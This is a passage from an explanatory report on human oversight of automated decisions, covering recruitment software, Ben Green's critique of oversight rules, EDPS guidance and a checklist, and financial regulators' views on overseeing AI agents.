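The second option is more honest than a token review, because applicants learn that software rejected them and how to challenge the decision. Many recruiters may already work this way. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals automated rejections entirely.

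The regulator's findings are about how employers reached their decisions and do not show that the decisions were wrong. A low-scoring applicant whom nobody considered may still have been unsuitable. A person who considers every applicant may also make worse choices than the software, and the legal test does not measure how good the choices are.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green doubts that stricter versions of these rules would protect people. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. He argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

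According to Green, the documents that call for meaningful input usually expect three things of a reviewer:

- **Authority to override the algorithm.** American judges already have this authority over risk scores for defendants. They have often used it to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
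- **An understanding of how the algorithm works.** In experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.
- **Independent judgement.** Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules do harm when oversight fails. They make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The public prefers to have a human reviewer regardless of how many errors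 the reviewer catches, which adds to this danger.

He also finds a contradiction in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a defendant whose judge had seen a risk score before sentencing him. The state's Supreme Court approved such scores because judges keep their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change some, the court could not rely on judges' discretion to dismiss its concerns about errors and bias.

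### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. He does not want governments to let algorithms run without a human.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable at all. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green would include facial recognition by police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

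| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must test the combination, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use it, and monitor how staff respond to the algorithm after launch. Before using the algorithm, the agency must publish its report and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use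 surveillance technology.

A city considering the ranking software for its own hiring could first give recruiters a batch of past applications, half with the ranking and half without. It would adopt the software only if the recruiters chose better candidates with the ranking. The city would learn far more from this test than from requiring a recruiter to sign every rejection.

Green's evidence is stronger against assuming that oversight works than against oversight itself. In one evaluation he cites, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Under his proposal, an agency could keep a human reviewer who passed the tests.

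Public approval has limits too. A council may be no better than a reviewer at spotting a technical flaw, and a majority may accept a system whose errors fall mainly on a minority. Green's proposal is for governments, and a private employer has no elected council to ask.

### The EDPS reply: design the oversight and test it

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) devotes a long section to false assumptions about oversight, including the belief that a human reviewer can make up for a defective system. It then describes how organisations can make oversight work.

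It adopts four conditions from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, information with which to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. Advisers in Poland's employment offices lacked real freedom to override. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

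The condition about intentions may be the hardest to meet. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in personnel and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. Although they had the authority to correct an unfair system, they were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

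The EDPS recommends changing the conditions in which reviewers work:

- Employers should give them enough time and protect them from reprisals for overriding the system.
- Training should include real failures of the system.
- For critical decisions, a second person can check the first person's decision, or both can judge the case independently, as radiologists do in double reading.
- Outside auditors should examine the reviewers as well as the software. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases.

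The 95 per cent figure, like the approval rate for coding agents, means little unless auditors also know what officers did when the system was wrong.

The EDPS accepts that nobody can review every output in real time when volume is high, so it allows organisations to check a sample. It warns that these checks usually happen after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. It therefore recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which combines an audit sample with selective review.

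### A checklist for proportionate oversight

In May 2026 the EDPS turned this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It calls for formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and allows lighter arrangements where it is lower. More than one person should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Other items include a maximum workload for each shift, authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and periodic tests of how well people decide without the software.

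The checklist also recommends regularly planting errors, provided this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. This answers part of Green's first objection, because it would show an institution whether its reviewers can do the job. The EDPS and Green agree about systems that need frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The checklist says an institution should not put such a system into use until it has fixed the problem.

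However, the checklist does not set a pass mark. An institution could plant errors, find that its reviewers catch 30 per cent of them and still tick the box. The checklist is also voluntary, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance.

The checklist's advice on sampling needs adjusting to the number of decisions. It suggests auditing a defined share of logged decisions, such as 10 per cent. For the 500 job applications, that means checking 50 decisions. Even if all 50 were correct, as many as 27 of the 500 could be wrong at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a system that makes a million decisions, it means 100,000 checks, far more than an institution needs to estimate the overall error rate.

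### Financial regulators and responsibility for the whole system

Financial regulators have another reason to doubt human approval, because AI agents may act too often and too fast for people to approve each action. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this concern at a central banking conference in Portugal in June 2026. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Breeden thought relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". In the speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also warned that AI models' abilities seemed to be growing faster than before.

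Seers also reported a survey that found 52 per cent of finance firms already used agents. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks but that this could change quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon also quotes her as saying that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 at which participants from banks and insurers made a similar point. They said the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the results of whole systems. Firms have an interest in this view because approvals cost money and slow down the use of AI, but they may still be right about the volume of decisions.

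A careful reviewer would also miss some of the dangers that worry Breeden. She warned that agents could make markets more volatile by responding alike to the same trigger. If agents at 20 banks each proposed selling the same bond after the same news, a person at each bank might reasonably approve the sale, and the price would still collapse. The Bank of England is considering market-wide measures, such as circuit breakers and kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash.

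Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consider overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. The FSB's draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is less sceptical of human approval than the executives' view might suggest.

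The FSB lists human approval of every decision as one of six common forms of oversight. It considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. The other forms include intervention only when needed, high-level control over how much autonomy a system has, kill switches, and a right for customers to appeal. For agents that handle payments, it suggests a simple form of selective review, with human approval or two authorisations required above a certain value.

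The FSB's draft guidance, published for consultation in June 2026, describes its practices as a non-binding menu for firms. It suggests that firms investigate staff who approve everything an agent recommends. It also accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring, though institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

Like Amazon's rule that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it, this gives people a reason to be careful. It also addresses Green's complaint that front-line staff are blamed for choices made by people above them. But it does little for a customer the system wrongly refuses unless that customer can also get the decision changed.

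Banks also remain subject to data protection law. If software refuses a loan without meaningful human involvement, the refusal is solely automated, even if the bank monitors the system closely. A UK bank can usually make such decisions if it provides the safeguards, but an EU bank needs one of the three exceptions. From December 2027, the EU bank must also meet the AI Act's oversight duties for credit assessment. Banks have more freedom over an agent's routine internal steps, such as collecting documents for a file, because these usually don't significantly affect anyone until the bank makes a decision.
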